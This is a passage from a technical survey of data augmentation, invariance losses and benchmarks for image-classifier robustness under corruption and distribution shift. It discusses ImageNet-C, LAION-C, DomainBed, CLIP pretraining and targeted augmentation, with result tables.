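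### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If much of the success on ImageNet-C comes from augmentations resembling the test corruptions, the same methods should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online, and selected the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. The new set includes checkerboard patterns, concentric waves, sparkles and the distortion of light passing through water. They adjusted the severities so that a network with only default augmentation had about the same error rate on the old and new sets. They also fixed the selection procedure before seeing any results for the augmentation methods, so they could not have picked corruptions to make particular methods fail.

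The table shows average error rates for ResNet-50. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image, and ANT adds noise from a distribution trained adversarially to be difficult for the classifier. Stylized-ImageNet gives photographs the textures of other pictures. DeepAugment passes photographs through an image-processing network while disturbing its internal calculations. The last column is each method's improvement over the baseline on the new set divided by its improvement on the old set.

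| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

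Every augmentation method did worse on the new set but still beat the baseline. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions Patch Gaussian lost almost all of its advantage over the baseline, while AugMix kept more than half. The CIFAR-10 results were similar. AugMix had error rates of 11.1% on the old set and 16.0% on the new one, compared with about 27% for the baseline on both, so it kept 70% of its improvement, while Patch Gaussian kept 33%.

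Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. These showed no consistent decline on the new corruptions, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

| Network | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt with weakly supervised pretraining | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1% | 52.2% |
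| Small vision transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| ResNeSt | 44.4% | 41.6% |

ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix has a lower error on ImageNet-C than the vision transformer (41.0% versus 44.5%), but the vision transformer is ahead by seven points on the dissimilar corruptions. A ranking can therefore reverse depending on which corruptions are chosen. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, because the networks differ in architecture and training.

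Even the average over ten new corruptions depends heavily on which ones it includes. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error rate on single-frequency waves from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would show no real improvement, with average error rates of 57.3% and 57.2% compared with 57.4% for the baseline. AugMix would still do better, at 54.3%.

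Some methods made classifiers less accurate on some corruptions. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian raised the error rate from 42.9% to 59.5% for colour fringes, which appear when a lens focuses colours in slightly different places. On ImageNet, ANT raised it from 49.4% to 56.9% for checkerboards. ANT searches for difficult noise, so the developer doesn't have to choose its exact form, but it still adds only noise and can fail on other kinds of damage.

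Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure may have failed for blue noise sample, a selected corruption that resembles impulse noise in concept. All the augmentation methods reduced the error on it. The decline of Stylized-ImageNet is also hard to attribute to resemblance, since its images look unlike the corruptions on either list. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it helps mainly with high-frequency corruptions, which are rarer in the new set.

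### The case for broad augmentation

The same experiments also support continuing to use augmentation. A simple operation can protect against a more complicated corruption that looks similar, as shifted copies do against motion blur. Only a small share of the training images needs to resemble a given corruption. In the subset experiment, adding many irrelevant transformations made results about one point worse, while having no similar ones made them about five points worse. Developers who don't know which corruptions to expect therefore have good reason to include many different operations, because each one extends the range of corruptions the network can handle and only slightly worsens its performance on the others.

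This fits the order of the results, in which methods with varied operations, such as AugMix and DeepAugment, kept more than half of their improvement, while those built around noise kept less. It also fits the failure Geirhos and colleagues observed. Their eight distortions differed from one another, but apparently none was similar enough to the omitted noise in the features the network used.

Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with the augmentations as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions and several augmentation schemes combine only about ten operations. A method tuned on those 15 corruptions can easily overfit them, so Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning on one group of corruptions and testing on a dissimilar group. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for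 tuning, but these include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which are too similar to the test corruptions for this purpose.

Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Mintun and colleagues tested the HSIC-loss or worst-case training that reweights examples or groups, but both tested worst-case training that alters the images, ANT in one study and ordinary adversarial training in the other. Averaged over four networks, adversarial training lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10-C only from 29.0% to 27.2%, while AugMix lowered it to 12.5%. Adversarial training also raised the error rate on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%. The only loss in these comparisons that directly rewards equal predictions for an image and its copies is AugMix's consistency penalty, and Hendrycks and colleagues measured its separate effect only on the original corruptions. Mintun and colleagues report an 11.1% error rate for AugMix,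 which matches the full method with its penalty, so their test does not show whether the penalty also helps against dissimilar corruptions.

### Generated images and a theory of coverage

More recent methods get their variety from generative models. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) replaced some training photographs with images generated by a diffusion model and gave some of the images the style of paintings. They used a million generated images and 1,000 paintings. They reasoned that generated images have good shapes but slightly unrealistic textures, which style transfer replaces.

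The method from Siedel and colleagues had error rates of 6.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 25.1% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 11.2% and 35.9% for AugMix in its own ablation. AugMix used a different network, so the training images may explain only part of the difference. Rule-based augmentation still has a role, since Siedel and colleagues found that their images combined well with TrivialAugment, which applies randomly selected simple operations, though not with every method they tried.

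They also found that the most realistic images are not necessarily the most useful. Stylising all the generated CIFAR-10 images raised the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, from 2.5 to 52, and a higher value normally means lower quality. But on CIFAR-100, with 70% generated images, accuracy on both clean and corrupted images was highest when they stylised 40% to 50% of the generated ones. This agrees with the view that variety matters more than realism. However, the 93.5% and 74.9% figures are for the established corruptions, and Stylized-ImageNet had kept only a third of its improvement on dissimilar ones.

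Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a theory that does not depend on resemblance to the test corruptions. They assume that an augmentation can produce every image within some distance of the original. A network with a low loss on all these images should also keep a low loss when its parameters change slightly, a property known as a flat minimum. From this they derive a bound of the form

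$$\text{target loss} < \text{augmented training loss} + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Div}(\text{source},\text{target}) + \text{complexity term}.$$

Augmentation with wider coverage reduces the bound's complexity term. The divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that source and target assign to the same set of images. If the corrupted images lie outside the source support, half the divergence is 1. The bound includes this half, so it is greater than 1 and gives no guarantee for a loss between 0 and 1. It is therefore informative mainly for shifts that leave source and target overlapping, which most corruptions do not.

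Yoo and Yoon's experiments are more informative than the bound. They measured how often each method produces images close to the original, and they report that methods that produce many such images improve robustness more consistently across different shifts. On CIFAR-100, AugMix produces many nearby images, while DeepAugment and a style-transfer method produce almost none. But producing nearby images does not guarantee the coverage that the theory assumes. About a dozen random numbers determine the mixing weights and operation strengths in an AugMix copy, while a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so AugMix can produce only a small fraction of the images near the original. Gaussian noise can change an image in every direction, yet training with it lowered accuracy on fog by 18 points. Nearby coverage may help, but it can't be sufficient for robustness to unknown corruptions.

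### Corruptions that are new to models trained on web images

The original benchmarks rely on researchers knowing what is in the training data. This was reasonable for ImageNet, but many later models learned from enormous collections of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images with noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage like those in ImageNet-C. Training on such a collection is in effect unplanned augmentation, so high accuracy on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity with the corruptions rather than robustness to unknown ones.

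They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. *Mosaic* replaces each small tile of the photograph with a piece of another photograph of similar colour. *Glitched* shifts blocks of the image and its colour channels, and *vertical lines* redraws the image with short line segments. Two more cover the object, one with geometric shapes and the other with patches from other photographs. The last makes neighbouring squares alternately lighter and darker. The benchmark has 16 classes, five intensities and more than 130,000 images.

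Li and colleagues checked that the new images are less familiar by measuring their Fréchet inception distance from the web collection, which was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Across 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about five in six pairs of models come out in the same order. ImageNet-C is therefore still informative for models trained on web images, but it misses some of the differences between them.

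The best model in the main comparison, a large vision transformer, EVA, averaged 67.5% on LAION-C. Human observers, who viewed each image for 2.5 seconds, averaged 47.0%, and the best of them reached 55.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 19.9%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. They also differ in size, architecture and training data, which makes it impossible to tell how much of EVA's lead comes from augmentation.

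Another experiment shows how much a developer gains from knowing the corruption. Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on web images and trained it further on ImageNet photographs altered with the exact LAION-C distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
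| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for geometric shapes and patches, the two distortions missing from the table. Accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Before this training, the model misclassified about half of the images made of vertical lines, although those images contained enough information to classify nearly all of them. Li and colleagues did this training only to check that the benchmark is solvable, and they ask others not to train on the benchmark.

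High scores on LAION-C do not always mean that a model recognises the object. At the strongest level, patches from other photographs cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think models classify some of these images from what remains of the background. That works when the background matches the class, as it does here because every distorted image started as an ordinary ImageNet photograph.

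## Comparisons of many methods and tests on shifts met in practice

A paper that introduces a method usually compares it with a few others, on data and settings its authors chose. Larger comparisons run many methods under one protocol, which tests whether the reported advantages hold elsewhere.

### DomainBed: fourteen methods under one protocol

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with 14 methods and seven image collections, each divided into environments. Every experiment hides one environment for testing and trains on the others. For each method and hidden environment, DomainBed tries 20 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and penalty strength. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in total.

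Two of DomainBed's seven collections consist of MNIST digits, rotated in one and coloured in the other. The other five contain photographs, drawings or camera-trap images. On these five, every method, including ERM, starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trains on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images. Results on these five therefore show what a loss adds to augmentation and pretraining, but not whether it could replace them.

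The table shows accuracy in the hidden environments, with settings chosen on source data. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of a network's features across environments, had the highest average accuracy of the 14 methods.

| Method | Rotated digits | Average of all seven collections |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.0% | 66.6% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.7% | 65.4% |
| Group worst-case training | 98.0% | 64.8% |
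| Risk extrapolation (variance version) | 97.9% | 65.6% |
| CORAL | 98.0% | 67.5% |

No method was significantly better than ERM. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), group worst-case training and risk extrapolation averaged lower than ERM mostly because of one collection, DomainNet, where they reached 33% to 34% and ERM reached 41%. Without DomainNet, all four methods average between 70% and 71%.

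Some published advantages disappear under a common protocol. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a method called representation self-challenging had the best published result, 87.8%. In DomainBed it reached 85.2%, slightly below ERM's 85.5%.

The rotated digits are a weak test of unknown shift. The collection has six environments, with digits at 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, and every method trains on five of them, so the training data already include rotation. When 30 degrees is the hidden angle, the network only has to interpolate between 15 and 45 degrees. ERM's error rate was about 1% at each of the four middle angles. It rose to 4.1% at 0 degrees and 3.6% at 75, which are the only test angles outside the training range, each by just 15 degrees. In the test by Greenfeld and Shalit, by contrast, the training data contained no rotated digits.

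DomainBed does not augment digit images. In the 2020 version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that rotating the training images would use too much prior knowledge, because everybody knows what changes between these environments. This rule is sensible for comparing losses, but a developer who had seen digits at five angles would rotate the training images.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also trained ERM without augmentation and with a smaller network. They report that augmentation raised average accuracy by 0.5 points and that the larger network raised it by 3.7. These averages include the two collections of digit images, where neither the augmentation nor the network changed. Over the other five collections, augmentation added 0.8 points and the larger network added 5.3.

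The effect of augmentation also varied. It raised accuracy by 4.6 points on camera-trap images (with standard errors of about two points) and by 2.3 on PACS, but lowered it by about one point on two other collections. One of these was OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) instead found a gain on OfficeHome, where ERM reached 66.5% without augmentation, 67.6% with standard augmentation and 66.8% with stronger colour changes. Generic crops and colour changes thus seem to raise or lower accuracy by about a point on such data. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, this may understate their value, because the pretrained network had already learned from augmented images.

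### Choosing settings without target data

Most invariance losses have a strength that somebody must choose, and a poor choice can cost more than the method gains. In ordinary machine learning, the developer tries several values and keeps the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. Under an unknown shift, no held-out data come from the target. DomainBed compares three ways of choosing:

- *Source validation* uses held-out images from the training environments. It assumes that the target resembles them.
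- *Leave-one-out validation* trains repeatedly with one training environment missing and measures accuracy on the missing one. It assumes that the target differs from the training environments about as much as they differ from each other.
- *Target validation* uses labelled images from the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, but it shows how much better choices could help.

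The choice of rule can change the ranking. The table separates the coloured digits, where $P(y|x)$ changes by design, from the other six datasets. In the 2020 version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz judged that the environment probably does not affect how the label depends on the image in those six.

| Method | Coloured digits, source validation | Coloured digits, target validation | Other six, source validation | Other six, target validation |
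|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 57.8% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 52.0% | 67.7% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| Group worst-case training | 52.1% | 61.1% | 66.9% | 69.1% |
| Risk extrapolation | 51.8% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 58.6% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

On coloured digits, IRM beats ERM by ten points if developers use target data to choose settings, and by half a point if they do not. The source images used for validation contain the same misleading link between colour and label as the training images, so validating on them favours networks that rely on colour. IRM can learn to ignore colour, but a developer without target data cannot tell which settings achieve this.

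On the other six collections, IRM stays behind ERM even with target validation. This agrees with the theorem by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM has no real advantage when only the inputs change. (Its average there is lower with target validation than with source validation, which looks odd. DomainBed limits access to target data by considering only the final state of each network, so target validation has fewer candidates to choose from.)

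Leave-one-out validation gave worse results than source validation, although it seems closest to the real problem. ERM's average over all seven collections fell from 66.6% to 63.2%, mostly because of the coloured digits. CORAL reached 65.0% under this rule, 1.8 points above ERM. The difference was not statistically significant, but it contradicts the paper's statement that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of the rules.

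Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They also note that many of the methods reduce to ERM when the penalty strength is zero, which helps explain why so many scores are close to ERM's. A developer with data from a single source can validate only on that source. Greenfeld and Shalit worked within this restriction, using source data alone to set the regularisation for the HSIC-loss.

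### Nineteen methods and three kinds of shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, compared 19 methods on six image collections and trained more than 85,000 models. They describe each image by attributes, including the label, such as an object's shape, and a nuisance, such as the object's colour or the hospital the image came from. Only the frequencies of the attributes change, while the way they produce an image stays fixed. If every image shows its label clearly, this is covariate shift.

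They built three kinds of shift from the label and one nuisance attribute. In a *spurious correlation*, the label and the attribute go together in most training images but not in the test set. For example, nearly all hearts in the training set are red. In *low-data drift*, some values of the nuisance attribute are rare in training. In *unseen data shift*, some values are missing from training, so the test images lie outside the support of the training distribution.

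No method was best in every case. Learned augmentation was the most consistent under spurious correlation. It uses a generative network called CycleGAN to change only the nuisance attribute of a training image, and it needs labels for that attribute. Pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent under low-data drift, and pretraining and simple augmentation did best on unseen attribute values. But pretraining helped most on the synthetic collections and was not the best choice on Camelyon17 (microscope images of tissue from several hospitals) or iWildCam (camera-trap photographs).

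Simple augmentation worked when it imitated a change that occurred in the data. Random colour changes were essential on two collections of rendered or photographed objects, where colour varied independently of the label, but they lowered accuracy on Camelyon17. Methods that make a network's features independent of the environment, including IRM and CORAL, brought limited gains and were rarely much better than simple augmentation. The best of them was DANN, which trains a network's features so that a second network cannot predict which environment an image came from.

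Results also depended on the details of the task. On small images of coloured shapes, every method handled unseen values perfectly when colour was the label and shape was the nuisance, but not when the roles were reversed. When the training set was small, simple augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation still helped.

The results of Wiles and colleagues agree with DomainBed's more than their paper suggests. They present their results as evidence of progress over ERM, in contrast to DomainBed, but their gains come mainly from pretraining and augmentation. DomainBed's ERM baseline already used both on all its photographs and drawings. Where the two studies test the same kind of loss, both find small and inconsistent benefits.

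The later study gives limited evidence about unknown shifts. Wiles and colleagues selected settings on validation images that matched the test distribution or, when the test images came from unseen hospitals or camera locations, on images from other unseen hospitals or locations. Their results therefore show what each method can do when a sample of shifted data is available. They also ran AugMix without its consistency penalty, so the comparison does not test the effect of adding such a penalty to augmentation.

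### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) extends the DomainBed result beyond images to classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It tests shifts such as new kitchens in recordings from head-mounted cameras, new motor speeds, and a change of language and culture in recognising sentiment. Specialised methods again gave only marginal gains over ERM.

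The paper acknowledges that better tuning might improve the specialised methods, but argues that limited tuning cannot explain the result because it also affects ERM. That argument is not quite convincing, because a method with a penalty has an extra setting to tune, so limited tuning can hurt the specialised methods more.

An invariance constraint can beat augmentation even when both use the same transformation. In one experiment in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a network learned how images change between environments and produced altered copies of coloured digits. ERM trained on these copies clearly beat the baselines. A method that required the classifier to treat an image and its copy alike scored more than 20 percentage points higher than that. This supports the use of consistency penalties, but the result comes from the dataset in which $P(y|x)$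 changes, where ignoring colour directly improves test accuracy.

*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* gives another example of the loss affecting whether augmentation helps. Its method trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class from different environments. Stronger colour changes lowered ERM's accuracy on OfficeHome but improved this method.

### Does web-scale pretraining remove the shift?

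Changing the pretrained network now makes a much larger difference than changing the loss. CLIP networks learned to match images with their captions, using several hundred million examples from the web. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained a linear classifier on the features of a large CLIP network with ordinary ERM. The classifier averaged 98.6% on the hidden styles of PACS, where DomainBed's ERM had reached 85.5% with a ResNet-50. The best and worst of the 14 methods in DomainBed were less than four points apart on the same collection. The paper's own method, which adds information about the environment, also reached 98.6%, so it had no measurable benefit with this network.

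These scores do not show that CLIP can recognise objects in a style it has never seen, because the web images it was trained on include many sketches, cartoons and paintings. The style held out in PACS is held out only from the last stage of training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this exposure by training CLIP models on web images sorted into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings. Training examples in the same style as the test images explained a significant part of CLIP's performance. The paper concludes that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation to new distributions, and that the difficulties known from ImageNet models remain.

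Variety in the training data also helps. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles. Models trained on many styles other than the test style did better on the test style than models trained mostly on natural photographs. Similarly, many varied augmentations help more with image corruptions than a few narrow ones.

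Pretraining therefore both includes many shifts in advance and improves performance on some that it does not include. However, a developer often cannot search the pretraining data. The data almost certainly includes cartoons, but it is much harder to tell whether it includes images like those from a particular hospital's new scanner.

A pretrained model can also help a developer find what the training data lack. Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, trained a small "student" network to imitate a large pretrained "teacher". In one test, the student had to tell women from men in photographs of celebrities. All the women in the training data were young and blond, and all the men were old and not blond. The student disagreed with the teacher on 2,351 test images, and 96% of these showed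 groups missing from the training data, such as older women.

Their method, ConfiG, looks for images that cause such disagreements. It uses an image generator to alter training photographs, and searches for a version that makes

$$f_y(x)^2 + \big(1-t_y(x)\big)^2$$

small, where $f_y$ and $t_y$ are the probabilities that student and teacher give to the intended label $y$. The sum is small when the teacher is confident of the label and the student is not. The teacher also provides the check on labels that the adversarial method of Volpi and colleagues lacks. Popp and colleagues report that ConfiG had the best or second-best average accuracy among methods that augment with image generators, and that it improved accuracy on the worst-off group. Nobody has to name the missing groups, but the teacher has to classify them correctly, and it can do so only because its own training covered them.

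### The HSIC-loss on cells from a new microscope

The best evidence for the HSIC-loss on a practical shift comes from cell microscopy. Greenfeld and Shalit used 64-by-64-pixel images of mouse cells, each stained with one of seven fluorescent proteins. The classifier has to identify the protein. Laboratory conditions affect such images even when the biology is the same, and the four test sets have increasingly different conditions. The two networks they compared had the same 11-layer architecture and trained on randomly cropped and flipped images.

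| Test images | Cross-entropy | HSIC-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training plates | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Same plates, different wells | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| Different days | 91.7% | 93.4% |
| Different day and microscope | 93.8% | 95.3% |

The HSIC-loss removed about a quarter of the errors on images from a new day and microscope. Since both networks used crops and flips, this is the gain from adding the loss to augmentation. Crops and flips do not imitate a different microscope, so the test also fits the case where a developer uses the usual augmentations and then meets an unexpected shift.

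However, about half of the HSIC-loss's 1.5-point advantage over cross-entropy is greater accuracy in general, and only the rest comes from a smaller drop under the shift. The HSIC-loss was already 0.8 points more accurate on held-out images from the training plates, where nothing had changed. Moving to the new day and microscope lowered accuracy by 4.6 points with cross-entropy and by 3.9 with the HSIC-loss.

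The advantage also shrinks when the classifier averages its predictions over five crops of each test image. With this averaging, Greenfeld and Shalit reached 95.4% on the new microscope using the HSIC-loss, compared with 94.6% for the cross-entropy result published with the collection. Averaging over crops thus raised the accuracy of cross-entropy by about half as much as switching to the HSIC-loss had.

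The last test set has more than 30,000 images, so the chance selection of images hardly affects the result. But these images come from only one plate per protein, so they share most of their conditions, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary over repeated training runs. The two networks also used different learning rates. It is encouraging that the HSIC-loss was better on all four test sets, but all four were used to compare the same two training methods on one collection.

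In a second practical test, Greenfeld and Shalit predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, which is regression rather than classification. They trained linear models on three seasons of a year and tested them on the fourth. The HSIC-loss reduced the variance of the errors compared with least squares in six of eight cases. Five of these six reductions were tiny, and the increases in the other two cases were larger. Averaged over all eight cases, both methods had a variance of 29.9. The relation between weather and rentals, which the HSIC-loss assumes is fixed, may also have changed between seasons.

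### Targeted augmentation

Generic augmentation changes whatever is easy to change. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) asked which features it should change. They divide input features into four types by whether the features vary between environments and whether they help predict the label in every environment.

| | Predicts the label everywhere | Does not |
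|---|---|---|
| Varies between environments | Habitat in the background | Exact arrangement of trees |
| Does not vary | The animal | The animal's position in the picture |

In camera-trap photographs, generic augmentation such as flipping the picture changes only details such as the animal's position. Making the classifier ignore everything that varies between cameras would also discard the habitat, which helps identify a blurred animal because, for example, an elephant is very unlikely in a Guatemalan forest. Targeted augmentation randomises the exact background but keeps the habitat.

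The theory concerns linear regression with unlimited data from each of $D$ training environments. Let $p$ be the number of features that vary between environments. When $D$ is smaller than $p$, the expected excess error without augmentation is at least

$$\Big(1-\frac{D}{p}\Big)\,C,$$

where $C$ is the excess error of a model that ignores all $p$ features. With few environments, a model can learn to recognise each one by its irrelevant details and infer the useful information from them, which fails in a new environment. (The relation between $x$ and $y$ in the training data then differs from the relation elsewhere, so this goes beyond pure covariate shift.) Generic augmentation has the same lower bound. Randomising all $p$ features gives an error of exactly $C$, however many environments there are.

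Targeted augmentation leaves only the useful features to learn from. Once there are enough environments for this smaller set of features, the excess error shrinks at a rate of $\log D/D$, where $D$ is the number of environments. The simulations had five useful features and 500 misleading ones, so the total, $p$, was 505. With 50 environments, the bound for training without augmentation is 90% of $C$. More images from the same 50 environments would not lower this bound.

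Gao and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets. For iWildCam, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also photographed that species. For Camelyon17, they varied the colours of the two dyes used to stain tissue. For BirdCalls, they pasted bird calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the recording level. The macro F1 score in the table combines missed and false detections and gives every species equal weight.

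| Collection | Training environments | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 243 cameras | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| BirdCalls (macro F1) | 9 microphones | 31.8% | 37.8% |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 3 hospitals | 75.3% | 90.5% |

The other methods included generic augmentation, IRM, CORAL and DANN. On iWildCam, the invariance losses mostly scored below training without augmentation (30.2%). Further tests support the reasoning about habitat. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera lowered the score from 36.5% to 34.7%, and mixing bird recordings from different regions lowered it from 37.8% to 33.7%. Both of these versions still scored higher than the best of the other methods.

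The result for Camelyon17 seems to conflict with the finding by Wiles and colleagues that random colour changes do harm there, but the two kinds of colour augmentation produce different images. A general colour change can produce tissue in colours that no hospital would see, whereas the targeted version varies the two dyes as laboratories do.

Despite large gains, the bird classifier scored only half as well on new microphones as on new recordings from the training microphones, where it scored 75.6%. Targeted augmentation also requires a developer to know which features mislead the classifier and have a way to alter them. For the camera traps, it requires an outline of each animal as well. It therefore suits developers who can describe how environments differ but don't know which environment comes next.

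Targeted augmentation helps less with a strong pretrained network. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP network on Camelyon17, it scored 96.0% without augmentation and 97.1% with it. On iWildCam, the scores were 43.5% and 45.5%. On both datasets, CLIP without augmentation did better than the smaller networks with targeted augmentation.

### Leaving out augmentations that match the test

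Because augmentations that resemble the test shift can inflate a score, some researchers now report a second result without them. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) trained classifiers to find faulty products, such as a box with a missing part, and tested them on darkened or zoomed-out images. They trained one version with the full set of augmentations, including changes in brightness and zoom, and another without those two groups but still with flips, blur and noise. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one.

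| Training | Unaltered images | Test with darkened and zoomed-out images |
|---|---|---|
| All augmentations | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Without brightness and zoom changes | 93.2% | 92.5% |

Efe and Temizel base their claim of robustness on the second row. The matching augmentations raised the score by 1.6 points on the altered images and 1.7 on the unaltered ones, so they made the classifier more accurate in general but hardly changed its sensitivity to the shift. Four existing methods that compare each test image with normal examples lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points on the altered images.

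Leaving out augmentations in the last stage of training is a limited precaution, because the classifier started from a network pretrained on a very large image collection that probably contained many dark pictures and small objects. Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position, and they cite an earlier benchmark's warning that robustness to simulated shifts may not carry over to real ones.

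### How often does P(y|x) stay the same?

Every guarantee for the HSIC-loss assumes covariate shift, in which only the inputs change. Evidence from tabular data suggests that this is not the usual case. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined naturally occurring shifts in five tabular data sets with 86,000 model configurations. The most common shifts were changes in $P(y|x)$, the probability of a label given the input. Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, and that findings from those benchmarks can fail when $P(y|x)$ changes.

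The later version of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reports that robust training methods performed no better than ordinary ones, and that their performance varied a lot with the type of shift. For worst-case training, the choice of model family and settings mattered more than the set of distributions or its size. This fits poorly with the theory, in which that set determines the guarantee.

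These results probably overstate the problem for images, because a table usually leaves out many causes of the label. If a model predicts income from age, education and occupation, people with identical entries can earn different amounts in two regions because local wages differ, and the table does not include local wages. A clear photograph of a dog shows nearly everything needed to label it, wherever it was taken.

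But many practical image tasks lie between these extremes. When a camera-trap photograph shows only a blurred shape, the most likely species depends on the region, so $P(y|x)$ changes from one camera to another. Two hospitals may also have different rules for labelling a borderline case. No study cited here measures how common such changes are in image data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz judge that the environment probably does not change the labelling rule in six of their seven collections, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

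The usual definition of a change in $P(y|x)$ fails when the inputs of two environments do not overlap. Chen and Xia propose a different definition for this case and an algorithm, DataShifts, that estimates both this change and the change in the inputs from samples. They prove that the estimates become reliable as the sample size grows. The method needs labelled examples from both environments, so a developer facing an unknown shift cannot apply it to the target. But a developer with training data from several hospitals or cameras could use it to check whether $P(y|x)$ differs between any two of them.
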